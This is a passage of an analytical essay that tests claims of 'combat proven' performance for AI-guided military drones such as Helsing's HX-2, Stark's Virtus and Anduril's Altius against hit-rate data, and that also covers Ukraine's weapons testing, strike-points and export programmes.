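The Donbas figure is the most damaging, partly because most of the losses came from problems with the drone itself and not from Russian countermeasures, according to POLITICO's report on the ministry's data. The data list unstable video transmission, limits in target acquisition and rigid sensor systems. Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*, which summarises a German newspaper's report on the same 14 cases, adds that the touch controls forced operators into risky manoeuvres.

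Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* instead attributes the 36 percent to Russian jamming. The two explanations may overlap. When the picture breaks up, a crew often can't tell whether the cause is a jammer or a weak transmitter, and a transmitter that works well in Bavaria may be too weak near Pokrovsk. Either cause would be a problem for a drone whose maker promised full resistance to jamming.

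Militarnyi reports that three people told Bloomberg launches had failed because of mechanical problems with the catapult. A faulty catapult is not evidence against the target-recognition software, but it still leaves soldiers without a drone in the air. It is unclear whether the 14 deployments in the Donbas included failed launches. If they did not, fewer than 36 percent of the drones that crews tried to launch there hit a target.

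The 59th Brigade apparently did count such failures. According to DraftIDF, its soldiers attributed the 20 percent of drones that missed to faulty catapult launches and extreme signal loss. So their experience does differ from the 14th Regiment's, perhaps because they had later drones or a better catapult. They also mentioned occasional manufacturing defects in propellers and asked for a larger warhead, which makes the account more believable than pure praise. But the evidence is weak, because it is a round percentage from a state-owned outlet, with no number of flights.

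### Could luck explain the difference?

Small samples produce erratic percentages, so a buyer should first check whether chance alone could account for the gap between Munster and the Donbas. An exact 95 percent interval gives the range of true hit rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. Its lower end is the hit rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. Its upper end is the rate at which a result at least this bad would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. (The rule of three puts the whole 5 percent on one side, so its bounds differ slightly from these.)

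For 17 hits in 17 launches the upper end is 100 percent, and the lower end solves

p^17 = 0.025

which gives p ≈ 0.805. For 5 hits in 14, the two ends solve

P(5 or more hits in 14) = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.128

P(5 or fewer hits in 14) = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.649

The interval is therefore about 80 to 100 percent for Munster and about 13 to 65 percent for the Donbas. These ranges do not overlap, so a single underlying hit rate is unlikely to explain both results.

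If 17 of the 31 results (22 hits and nine misses) were assigned to Munster at random and the other 14 to the Donbas, all nine misses would end up in the Donbas about once in 10,000 tries. The interval for Lithuania, 64 to 99 percent, just touches the one for the Donbas, but the same exercise would leave Lithuania with two or fewer misses only about once in 300 tries. Helsing is right that 14 flights are too few for a precise hit rate, but if the reported numbers are correct, they are enough to show that the drone did worse in the Donbas than on the range.

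That condition matters because the 17 hits come from press reports of a secret trial. Kohanets and Frolova report that the German armed forces at first declined to comment on the leaked results, citing security concerns. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* reports that Helsing co-founder Niklas Köhler also declined at a briefing to confirm the reported tests in Germany and with the British Army in Kenya. In its January 2026 statement, however, Helsing cited hit rates at or very close to 100 percent in Germany, the UK and Kenya.

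Even if the numbers are correct, they don't show what caused the gap. In Germany, the drones flew on a test range with no Russian forces opposing them. The Donbas crews were using a new product under fire, while in Lithuania Helsing had hardware and software engineers on site, according to Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer. Miller also told Axios that soldiers there had found the HX-2 able to fly under jamming, but jamming at an exercise may be much weaker or less varied than at the front. The testers may also have defined a hit differently. Most of these figures became public because someone chose to leak or announce them, so selective reporting could have widened the gap.

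The drones may also have differed. The documents behind the 5-in-14 figure do not make clear whether Germany was buying the variant flown in Ukraine, and Helsing told POLITICO that confidentiality clauses prevented it from discussing differences between customers' versions. Outsiders therefore cannot establish that the drones meet the same-version condition for treating a product as proven in use. As with the Patriot's upgrades, this uncertainty weakens the evidence from a bad record as much as from a good one.

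The range results show that the HX-2 can navigate to a target and hit it when the launch succeeds, the video link holds and the weather is suitable. The Donbas flights show that in 2025 these conditions were often not met. A brigade in Lithuania would need to know how often they are met now, against Russian jamming and with its own crews.

### The paused orders and Helsing's denial

On 19 January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on new orders from Helsing. Its main source was a presentation of 20 November 2025. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, by Kutielieva and Balachuk, attributes the presentation to a unit under General Gunter Schneider, the head of the German defence ministry's armed forces department. Bloomberg also spoke to five people in Germany and Ukraine who knew how the drones had performed. Three said jamming near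 the front cut the link between drone and operator.

The presentation also covered the HF-1. Helsing had signed a deal in 2024 to supply 4,000 of these drones and had delivered about half, but some 40 percent of those delivered were still in storage in Ukraine, Kyiv Post reports. Ukrainian critics considered the HF-1 expensive and ineffective, and the parties were converting the rest of the contract to the HX-2. Germany, which pays for the drones, did not plan to order more until Ukraine expressed interest.

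According to the presentation, both models lacked the AI components needed for terminal guidance, mid-flight guidance, and visual target acquisition, all of which they were supposed to have. If that is correct, the early flights in Ukraine hardly tested the functions that Helsing advertised, so they are not fair evidence either against the AI or for Helsing's sales claims about it.

Helsing rejected the report the same day. Helsing (2026) said that more than six Ukrainian units had asked to order the HX-2, and that the unit which tested it had requested over 1,000 more. It added that Ukraine had approved the drone for front-line use and listed it in a central ordering system. A company spokesperson called Bloomberg's main source "unapproved and unverified", according to The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*. A spokeswoman for the German ministry partly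 confirmed this, saying that the ministry's management had not reviewed or approved the presentation. This makes the presentation less authoritative, but its figures could still be accurate.

The two accounts of the orders can both be true, because front-line units may want a drone while the authorities that place orders hold back. The Defense Post reports that, according to Helsing, Ukraine's army had ordered more than 1,000 drones, but the company's own press release mentions only a request. Helsing also said that it was delivering several hundred drones a month to Ukraine, without specifying the model. Germany had delivered 600 HF-1s five days before, and about two weeks later Helsing told POLITICO that only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had been deployed at the front. The monthly deliveries therefore don't show how much combat experience the HX-2 had.

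### A crew near Pokrovsk

For DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a reporter accompanied a Ukrainian crew assigned to attack Russian supply routes with the drone. The crew chose the day carefully, taking wind, rain and cloud into account. On the first attempt, the motor did not start and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station, which a sergeant described as an occasional problem with this type. The drone took off on the second attempt, but clouds moved in, the pilot had difficulty navigating, and the crew aborted the flight.

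The crew hit a truck on its next mission, without the reporter present, and later showed DW the video from a reconnaissance drone. The soldiers credited better weather, which would make sense for a drone that navigates using images of the ground, although DW does not identify the cause of the navigation problem. One aborted flight and one hit are too few to give a hit rate, but the account helps explain how a drone with excellent results on the test range can do much worse in the field.

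The target recognition did work for this crew. The software could identify targets by itself, and once the pilot had confirmed one, the drone flew on alone. The commander, call sign Black, said the software could not detect whether a target had already been destroyed. A crew could therefore waste a drone on a wreck unless the pilot noticed. Black also said the HX-2, like most drones, was vulnerable to electronic warfare, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of full jamming resistance. The soldiers mentioned other shortcomings that they did not want to make public.

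The unit still wanted to keep working with Helsing. Its senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk, praised the HX-2's speed and manoeuvrability and thought Russia had nothing comparable. He said the HF-1 had also performed poorly at first, but Helsing had listened to the crews and improved it until it hit more than 50 percent of its targets around Pokrovsk. Such improvement is the best argument for sending an unfinished drone to war, but it also means the HF-1 had at least two quite different combat records within a short time.

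DW reported on 3 July 2026 that, according to Helsing, the HX-2 had "not flown in sufficient numbers at the front" for a fundamental assessment of its wartime performance. Helsing also said it was still adapting the drone to changing Russian jamming, but did not answer a question about the current hit rate. Less than a month earlier, a Helsing representative had told UNITED24 Media that the US Army had tried out "Ukraine-proven HX-2 drones" in Lithuania.

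 The caution of the statement to DW seems justified, and it leaves little basis for the sales line.

### The German purchase

Germany tested the HX-2 alongside the Virtus, a loitering munition from the Berlin start-up Stark. Stark also advertised AI for navigation and target recognition. By August 2025 the Virtus had made at least one confirmed strike in Ukraine, according to DroneXL (2025), so Stark could already have called it combat proven. In British and German trials that October, the Virtus missed its target in all four attempts.

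Two of the misses came in Kenya, where Stark brought four drones and launched two. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* quotes a person saying that both missed "considerably". The Jerusalem Post reports that in Germany, a Virtus veered off course, its battery caught fire and the wreckage fell into a wood. Investors and even competitors defended Stark, arguing that a company that never fails in trials is developing too slowly. That is a good argument for holding trials early but a poor one for fielding the drone early because, as Ukrainian soldiers told Resilience Media, people can die when new equipment works less well than what they already have.

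By early December, General Breuer reported a hit probability above 90 percent for both drones. Stark's earlier four misses in four attempts give an exact confidence interval of 0 to 60 percent for its hit rate, so either Stark had fixed something important or the new trials were easier. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing the number of launches and the conditions. Rheinmetall, the German arms company, had no working demonstrator to test, according to a Bloomberg report cited by DroneXL (2026).

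Two officials told POLITICO that the ministry was taking the poor results from Ukraine into account in its own assessment. On 25 February 2026 the budget committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, approved first contracts with Helsing and Stark Defence of about €270 million each. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* puts the planned quantities at 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus drones. That works out to roughly €63,000 per HX-2 and €123,000 per Virtus, but Helsing's price also covers warheads, software, ground equipment and support.

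The committee capped purchases at €1 billion per company, although the framework agreements could have been worth up to €4.4 billion in total. Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports that orders beyond the cap need renewed approval from parliament, while Großwald reports that each further release of money needs renewed approval. DroneXL (2026) reports that the ministry must also report to parliament on future spending.

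A further condition, which has more to do with reliability, is that Germany may buy series-production drones only after they have passed qualification. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the firm orders covered only the munitions needed for that process, while orders for the thousands of drones in the headlines were still conditional. STARK (2026) likewise says its main deliveries will begin after successful qualification, with several thousand systems due within the following two years.

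The contracts let development, testing and preparation for use overlap, which makes the purchase faster than a traditional one. Germany also legally classes the weapons as munitions, so they need no approval as aircraft. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch in diesem Jahr*, observes that delivering a product before it is fully developed would normally count as a failure, but is planned here because the ministry considers time scarcer than money. The ministry can update the drones or cancel the contracts if a company misses development milestones. In October 2026 it said both drones had reached a comparable level of qualification and only minor work remained, according to Сизов (2026), in *Німецька армія наступного місяця розпочне навчання з новими ударними безпілотниками*.

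The live-warhead trials took place mainly at Meppen, a military test range in north-western Germany. The Virtus completed them at the end of August and the HX-2 in mid-November. According to CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), each drone had to hit its assigned targets reliably, and its warhead had to detonate properly and have the intended effect. This was a more complete test than counting hits, because a drone that hits a tank still fails if its warhead does not go off. The procurement office announced success for both drones but did not give the number of shots or hits.

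Overall qualification was still under way when the office announced this on 19 November. The office planned first deliveries for training before the end of the year and wanted to equip the brigade in Lithuania from 2027. Other buyers are going ahead before Germany finishes qualification. hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026) reported on 4 December that soldiers of a reconnaissance regiment in Varde had become the first Danish unit to complete operator training on the Virtus.

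## Ukraine's programmes for testing, ranking and exporting weapons

Outsiders learned of the HX-2's poor results in Ukraine mainly from leaked German documents. Ukraine's government knows far more about how weapons perform at the front. Since 2025 it has built on that knowledge with programmes that test foreign products, reward units for confirmed strikes, compare rival AI systems and sell successful drones abroad. Brave1, a government agency that connects arms developers with the armed forces, is involved in most of them.

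The government also has a stake in the results, because it both keeps the combat records and sells the weapons. *Drone Deal*, an outline of export policy from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, presents technologies "tested and proven in real combat conditions" as the unique feature of the country's offer. The Army office that scored the Patriot in 1991 was in a similar position, since it was also responsible for the Patriot programme.

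### Test in Ukraine

Brave1 presented its "Test in Ukraine" programme on 17 July 2025 (Hubina, *Ukrainian defence-tech cluster Brave1 presents platform for testing foreign technologies*, 2025). The programme lets foreign companies test drones, ground robots, jamming equipment and AI software with Ukrainian soldiers.

A company applies online and must supply prices, photographs and video, technical specifications and a description of the product's benefits, a Brave1 spokesperson said in DSEI Gateway's *‘Test in Ukraine’ initiative attracts 45 international companies* (2025). Brave1 decides whether the product is suitable and agrees the format and conditions of the trial with the company, which needs an import permit to bring the equipment into Ukraine. The company can then send its own engineers to adjust the product on the spot, or hand it over to Brave1, which runs the trial after an online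 briefing. Soldiers give their opinion of the product in both cases, and when Brave1 runs the trial, the company also receives a report analysing the product's performance.

Innovation Agency Lithuania's *Testing opportunities in Ukraine*, a guide for Lithuanian firms, describes the trial conditions as "real or near-real", which covers both the front line and a training ground well behind it. The launch announcement, Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*, promised evaluation under real combat conditions, but the first participant, the German arms maker Diehl, tried its unmanned ground vehicle at a brigade's training ground. Soldiers who had used such vehicles in the war told Diehl what to change. Their advice was probably useful, but no enemy was trying to stop the vehicle. A company could truthfully advertise a trial like this as "tested in Ukraine",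 and a foreign ministry might easily take that to mean tested in combat.

About two weeks after the launch, 45 companies had applied. Kohanets's *Ukraine Emerges as Global Battlefield Lab for Next-Generation Drone Warfare* quotes Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, as saying that by May 2026 hundreds had applied and dozens were running tests, some on the battlefield. РБК-Україна's *Airbus тестуватиме свої технології в Україні* reported in July 2026 that Airbus Defence and Space had signed a memorandum with Brave1 to test its technology in Ukraine.

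Kohanets also describes a trial that succeeded in exposing a problem. Occam Industries, a British start-up that makes AI software for drones, brought European-made systems that had performed in early tests but proved poorly suited to the front. Brave1 introduced the company to Ukrainian manufacturers, and Occam's software now runs on Ukrainian drones that are due to go into combat. The drones' earlier combat record does not cover their use with Occam's software.

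The results also go out of date quickly. Oleksii Vyskub, Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, said manufacturers often update Ukrainian drones every three months. He could name only one Western company ready to work at that speed.

Brave1 gives its report to the company, and the programme's public descriptions do not mention publishing results. In 2025 it did not disclose applicants' names. This means a company can show customers a good report and withhold a bad one. The same is possible under Iron Range, a separate state programme that offers free tests on military ranges and an official expert opinion. Innovation Agency Lithuania notes that a company may apply again after improving its product, so a customer who sees only the latest report cannot tell how many failures came before it. The customer can ask for every report, although Ukrainian secrecy law may give the company a valid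 reason to refuse.

Codification, or registration with the defence ministry, requires more. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of military equipment samples*, a manufacturer must submit a test programme and a test report that confirms each characteristic it has declared, such as a range of 20 kilometres. For a foreign buyer, this file may be more useful than the words "combat proven" because it lists specific claims and the evidence for each.

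### From a strike to an order

Ukraine's points system for combat units, officially the Army of Drones Bonus but usually called ePoints, produces far more data than any test programme. Units earn points for confirmed results and spend them on the Brave1 Market, an online shop for military equipment. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Hrytseniuk told the Washington Post, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran under the title *Ukraine turns war into a video game*.

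The Post gives the example of a strike by the Spartan Brigade in April 2026. A drone found a Russian soldier in a field and flew at him, transmitting video until the picture cut out. A second drone then filmed his body. The brigade submitted both videos because the programme requires at least two for each claim. Units file their results through Delta, the armed forces' digital map and information system (Shevko, 2025), and receive points only after the video is checked.

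The soldier appeared to be an infantryman. Mykhailo Fedorov, now defence minister, wrote in 2025 that an infantryman was worth 12 points, but the government keeps the current values secret. At 12 points each, the brigade would need three such strikes to get a drone priced at 36 points (an invented figure). It then picks the drone from more than 800 products on the Brave1 Market and orders it directly from the manufacturer. The state pays and arranges delivery through the DOT-Chain Defence procurement system, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. These orders are in addition to the equipment that the state buys centrally.

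Fedorov said in autumn 2025 that 400 drone units were competing in the system, up from 95 that August (DroneXL, 2025). In its 2026 totals, the ministry counts more than 400 combat units in the updated programme. In less than a year, those units ordered more than 500,000 drones, and their orders of all kinds came to more than UAH 33 billion (roughly $735 million).

Officials now also award units points for reconnaissance, deliveries and evacuating people, as well as for destroying targets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026) adds army aviation, snipers and the mobile crews that shoot down Shaheds. In autumn 2025 the government doubled the award for killing or seriously wounding a Russian soldier, and hitting an enemy drone pilot now earns a unit twice as many points as hitting an infantryman. Hrytseniuk said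 battlefield conditions required the change, because Russia had pulled its vehicles back and was sending small groups on foot.

The ministry says the higher award has led to measurable improvements, and reports that over 35,300 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in March 2026. Emil Kastehelmi, an analyst at the Finnish group Black Bird, told the Post that such figures are hard to interpret because they do not separate the dead from the wounded, some of whom may return to fight.

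The change in point values also makes a drone's combat record harder to judge. A unit that earns more for hitting people will send more drones at people, so the record depends partly on what the government chose to reward at the time. A drone with thousands of confirmed strikes on infantry may have hardly any on armoured vehicles, and a buyer who expects to face tanks should ask for separate figures for each type of target.

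### Failures that earn no points

The check on each strike is stricter than anything the US Army had for the Patriot in 1991. Two videos from different cameras make it hard to count a near miss as a kill, and someone other than the crew decides whether a strike counts. The points are therefore fairly good evidence that a particular strike succeeded, but much weaker evidence of how often a drone succeeds, because a unit submits its hits and has no reason to submit its misses.

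If two units each make three confirmed strikes on infantry, the first using four drones and the second using 20, both receive 36 points, although the first unit's hit rate is 75 percent and the second's is 15 percent. The points are the same whether the second unit's other 17 drones failed to take off, lost their radio link or flew into a tree.

Failures do affect units indirectly. The second unit has used up 16 more drones for the same reward, and its pilots know which models failed. They will order something else next time if they can. UNITED24 Media describes this as an advantage of the system, because orders show which drones soldiers prefer in combat and help the government place longer contracts. I expect a pilot whose life may depend on the drone to choose more carefully than a distant office would. But orders also depend on price, delivery times and stock, and UNITED24 Media notes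 that smaller manufacturers often have trouble meeting demand. A drone may be popular simply because it is available.

The ministry combines the points with information from Delta, a system called Mission Control and other sources, and uses the result to set requirements for its central purchases. If those systems record every launch, the ministry could get a better measure by dividing hits by launches for each model and each software version.

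Harm to the wrong people is harder to find in the data because a strike on a civilian car earns no points and the unit can leave it out of its submissions. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One*, a legal analysis, argues that a points system can encourage soldiers to obey the law of armed conflict if its designers keep it within that law. This is plausible, since a unit that gets points only for lawful targets has a material reason to avoid others and knows that someone will watch the video. But the reviewer sees only what the unit sends, so the incentive discourages wasting drones on unlawful targets more than it discourages hiding mistakes.

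Even a submitted video can leave open whether a strike was lawful. In the Spartan Brigade's footage, the soldier threw his hands above his head and began to run as the drone approached. The Post describes this as panic. A fleeing soldier is normally a lawful target, but one who is clearly surrendering is not, and proof that the drone killed this soldier does not establish whether he was fleeing or surrendering.

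### The trial of AI guidance

In September 2026 the defence ministry reported a trial that avoids several of these problems. The ministry and Brave1 had invited seven companies to test modules for terminal guidance (Центр журналистских расследований, *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением*, 8 September 2026).

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a test in which seven companies each used a multirotor drone that could carry at least two kilograms. The drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and then hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

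All seven companies faced the same task and pass mark, and the buyer judged the results. The limit of three attempts also prevented companies from repeating the flight until they filmed a good hit. The ministry called it the first large-scale test of this technology under a single scenario with clear criteria. It reported that one company had failed, whereas sellers' brochures seldom mention failures, but it did not give the companies' individual scores.

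Three attempts are very few, however. If a module hits with probability p and its attempts are independent, its chance of passing is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

A module that hits 90 percent of the time has about a 97 percent chance of passing, and one that hits half the time has a 50 percent chance. Two hits in three attempts are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent, by the exact method used above for the HX-2. The trial can screen out products that hardly work, but it cannot rank the six that passed or show how reliable any of them is.

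The group result is somewhat more informative. If all seven modules hit only half the time, six or more would pass in about one trial in 16, so at least some of them probably hit more often than that under these conditions. But the trial measured only part of the modules' reliability and showed almost nothing about their safety. The ministry's description mentions no jamming, smoke or decoys, and no civilian vehicles near the target. A module that steered towards any moving vehicle could have passed.

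The ministry also reported that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it did not give the starting number or the number of attempts. The increase could come from better software or from many more flights, and probably both contributed.

The ministry's stated rule is that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". A pilot can follow this rule and still take their hands off the controls, if they make the decision before the software takes over. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone needs about 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. In that time, another vehicle can drive into view or people can get out of the targeted one. A pilot with a working video link might still be able to abort, but armies want terminal guidance largely because jamming often breaks that link. How well the rule protects bystanders therefore depends on whether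 the software stays on the target the person chose, which a trial with only one vehicle in view cannot test.

### Combat footage as training data

Ukraine's strike videos have also become a product. Foreign companies can use them to train software that recognises targets, and the defence ministry describes its collection of verified combat data as a core part of its cooperation with partners.

Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reports that up to 12 British defence firms will be able to train AI models on battlefield images through a protected platform called Avengers Labs. The firms cannot take the data off the platform, and Ukraine gets access to British AI technology in return. Under a June 2026 agreement involving even more material, the company Enabled Intelligence is to train models on 500,000 hours of drone video, according to Hale (2026)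 in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*.

Such data are hard to get any other way. Real footage contains mud, nets, burnt-out wrecks and bad transmission, which staged data sets tend to lack, so a model trained on real footage will probably do better at the front.

But training a model on combat data is not the same as using it in combat. A seller might advertise a model as "trained on real battlefield data", and a hurried buyer could take that to mean "battle-tested". The phrase describes the training data, and only trials or use can show how well the model performs. The choice of footage also matters, because if a company trains mostly on confirmed strikes, the footage will show many vehicles that crews found and few that everyone missed, though help would be most valuable in finding the missed ones.

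A shared data set can also give rival products the same weakness. If 12 companies train on the same five million frames and those frames contain few ambulances or farm vehicles, all 12 models may mistake such vehicles for military trucks. A ministry that bought two of these products to check one against the other would get less protection than it expected. Avengers Labs could reduce the risk by keeping some frames out of the training set and testing every model on them, since the data never leave the platform.

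### Interceptors for the Gulf

The best argument that a combat record has commercial value comes from the Gulf. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Iran attacked the Gulf monarchies with missiles and Shahed drones, the type that Ukraine had been shooting down for years. The Gulf states fired about 800 Patriot missiles in three days, according to the Moshe Dayan Center (2026), an Israeli research institute. Kullab and Arhirova report that the American manufacturer had produced only 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in all of 2025. After five weeks, the Gulf states had used about 80 percent of their stock of these interceptors.

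Ukraine already had cheap interceptor drones. Three Ukrainian producers told Kullab and Arhirova that the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United States had repeatedly asked for them. But Kyiv had banned weapons exports in 2022 and did not want companies to sell on their own. RBC-Ukraine's *Drone diplomacy* (2026) reports that Kyiv wanted political agreements first, partly because it feared that its technology would leak abroad without benefiting Ukraine.

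Ukraine sent specialists to the region before it allowed exports. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), President Volodymyr Zelensky said the first specialists travelled there on 10 March and Ukrainian teams were working with five countries by 20 March. He later said there were 228 experts in the region.

In April, Zelensky told reporters that Ukrainian personnel had shot down Shaheds in several Middle Eastern countries with Ukrainian-made interceptor drones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zelensky says Ukrainian forces shot down Shahed drones in Middle Eastern countries*. "This was not about a training mission or exercises," he said. He did not name the countries or say how many shootdowns were attempted or succeeded. His government was selling the interceptors, and he said openly that the partnerships would "be marketed".

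Even so, citing the interceptors' record in Ukraine to the Gulf states is a much better use of a combat record than most. The Gulf states faced the same class of drone that the interceptors had been hitting over Ukraine, so the record was relevant to them. The Bayraktar TB2's victories in Libya were not relevant to Poland in this way. The interceptors' record was also recent and covered a great many uses. *Helping the Gulf and Ukraine Build Their Counter-Drone Partnership* (Dent and Tavares, 2026) reports that Ukrainian firms built nearly 100,000 interceptors in 2025 and that Ukraine claims a success rate of over 60 percent for their missions.

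A success rate of 60 percent may look poor for air defence, but the price makes up for it. If each interceptor has a 60 percent chance and the attempts are independent, two interceptors stop a Shahed with a probability of 84 percent and three with about 94 percent:

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

Three interceptors cost at most about $6,000, far less than a Shahed, let alone a Patriot missile. Cloud or a poor radar track can make all three miss, so the chance of at least one hit is probably lower than it would be if the attempts were independent. Using three interceptors would still be a good bargain for a state running out of missiles.

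Ukraine also reported that it stopped nearly 92 percent of the 8,150 Shahed-type drones that Russia launched in May 2026, which means that more than 650 got through. That interception rate is for the country's whole air defence, including guns, missiles, aircraft and jamming, so a seller of interceptors cannot claim it for one product.

Weapons can also quickly become less effective when the enemy changes its own. The Moshe Dayan Center reports that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian missiles fell from 34 percent in August 2025 to 6 percent in September, partly because the missiles had begun to manoeuvre in their final phase. Russia now also uses jet-powered attack drones, and Ukrainian firms have developed a booster to help one of their interceptor drones catch them. A Gulf state should therefore check whether an interceptor's record comes from flights against the kind of drone that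 Iran is likely to send next.

### The crews, radars and training

The shootdowns in the Middle East showed that Ukrainian crews could use Ukrainian interceptors there, but not that Gulf crews could. Dent and Tavares explain that Ukrainian operators mostly place the interceptor in a drone's likely path and then pilot it by hand to the target. This takes many trained people, whereas Gulf forces are used to missiles that need little guidance from the crew after launch. More autonomous interceptors may eventually reduce the number of pilots needed, but Dent and Tavares doubt they will arrive soon enough.

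Operators also need to know where incoming drones are. In Ukraine, a network of sensors feeds Delta and an air-defence program called Krechet, which together track them in near real time. The networks are relatively open, so developers can connect new equipment quickly. Many Gulf systems are more closed, so connecting a Ukrainian interceptor to them may be harder than buying one.

The UAE seems to have run into both problems. It secured exclusive Gulf rights to the Ukrainian company SkyFall's interceptors, but a critical shortage of operators and incomplete integration hampered the first deliveries, according to Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026). Manufacturers had warned Kullab and Arhirova of both problems in March. This does not suggest that the drones themselves were faulty.

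Ukraine's government has made training and integration part of its export offer. Hrytseniuk told LB.ua (2026) that the country could sell "Defence as a Service", meaning drones together with the knowledge of how to use and combine different systems. This is safer for the buyer than receiving interceptors alone, but it also makes the buyer dependent for a long time on Ukrainian specialists who are needed at home.

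By mid-April Ukraine had signed ten-year agreements with Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar. According to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Signs 10-Year Defense Export Deals With 3 Middle East Countries*, Zelensky said the agreements provided for a defined amount of annual financing and that 11 more countries had made requests. But the Moshe Dayan Center says the memoranda signed so far impose no binding financial obligations on either side. Separate contracts that remain secret may explain some of the difference. The New Arab's *Drone diplomacy* (2026) says the agreements also differ in scope, and that the Saudi one lays a foundation for future contracts.

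RBC-Ukraine reported in May that Ukrainian jamming vehicles and anti-drone rifles were already going to the Middle East, and Dent and Tavares mention orders for thousands of interceptor drones from another company, TAF Industries. But the buyers had motives besides the drones' performance. Saudi Arabia wants to build up its own arms industry, the UAE wants stakes in Ukrainian start-ups, and all of them would like to depend less on Washington. They showed little interest in Zelensky's original proposal to swap interceptors for Patriot missiles, which they needed against Iran's ballistic missiles because interceptor drones cannot stop those.

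The legal route for exports took longer. Dent and Tavares date the reversal of the ban to 2025, but in May 2026 *Ukraine could lift arms-exports ban this year as would-be buyers line up* (Adamowski, 2026) still described it as a possibility. According to *Kyiv Clears First Official Export of Combat Drones* (Hrazhdan, 2026), F-Drones received the first official permit to export finished combat drones at the start of July and shipped 2,000 strike drones to the United States. F-Drones had won that order by placing sixth among 25 entrants in a Pentagon competition, so the American buyer had a competition result as well as a war record to judge by. American officials also asked to test other Ukrainian products themselves before going further with a wider agreement.

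Under the new procedure, a company may export finished military products only if the ministry has codified them or the armed forces have accepted them into service. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *New opportunities for Ukrainian manufacturers* puts the cost of a permit at 20 percent for finished products and 30 percent for components, and the ministry promises a decision within 30 days in simpler cases. CMS's *Ukraine* (2026), a law firm's guide for foreign customers, adds that the importing state must guarantee not to pass the goods on without Ukraine's consent. It must also report any modifications or software changes it makes to transferred technology.

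These conditions protect Ukraine's secrets and its own supply of weapons. CMS lists no duty to give the buyer failure rates or the results of earlier trials, so a customer who wants them has to write them into the contract. The customer should also plan for interruptions, because Ukraine can suspend a permit if its own forces need the product. A suspension might only delay delivery of an ordinary gun, but if the product is an interceptor that its makers revise every few months to keep up with changes in attacking drones, a long suspension could leave the buyer with an outdated version.

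## Anduril's drones and the Pentagon's push for speed

Anduril Industries, an American arms company founded in 2017, has sent drones to Ukraine since 2022 and has cited the war when selling new ones at home. In October 2024, around the time of a large US Army conference in Washington, it promoted several products by citing its "success in Ukraine", according to the Kyiv Independent's *'Battle-tested in Ukraine'*. James Acuna, a former CIA officer who advises on drones, told the newspaper that American drones could no longer be sold without the label "battle-tested in Ukraine". He said sellers could embellish because "nobody can fact-check".

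Acuna also described how cheaply a company could get the label before Ukraine set up its official test programme. Local organisers offered a three-day package for about €3,800, which included help with customs, a driver, a hotel and a military unit to evaluate the drone. Most of these trials took place in Zhytomyr region, west of Kyiv and far from the front.

Anduril's drones did go to the war, so the question is how well they worked there. Reuters and The Wall Street Journal published their findings in November 2025. Reuters based *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* on interviews with more than a dozen people. The title of the Journal's article, *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’*, quotes the company's reply.

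### Ghost and Altius

Early in the war, Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones, which look like miniature helicopters. Four people told Reuters that this first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare. A person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could throw a flight off course. Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time, and most Western drones were. Anduril redesigned the drone as Ghost X, and Prior said its performance in Ukraine from December 2023 proved that the company had dealt with the earlier faults.

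Altius is a winged drone that can watch an area or carry a warhead. Anduril called it battle-ready, and in March 2025 its founder, Palmer Luckey, said Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". A few hits on expensive radars could account for that total even if every other drone failed, and the total doesn't show how many drones Ukraine launched.

Ukraine's security service, the SSU, stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they kept losing their radio link and missing targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's findings. Anduril maintains that its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets.

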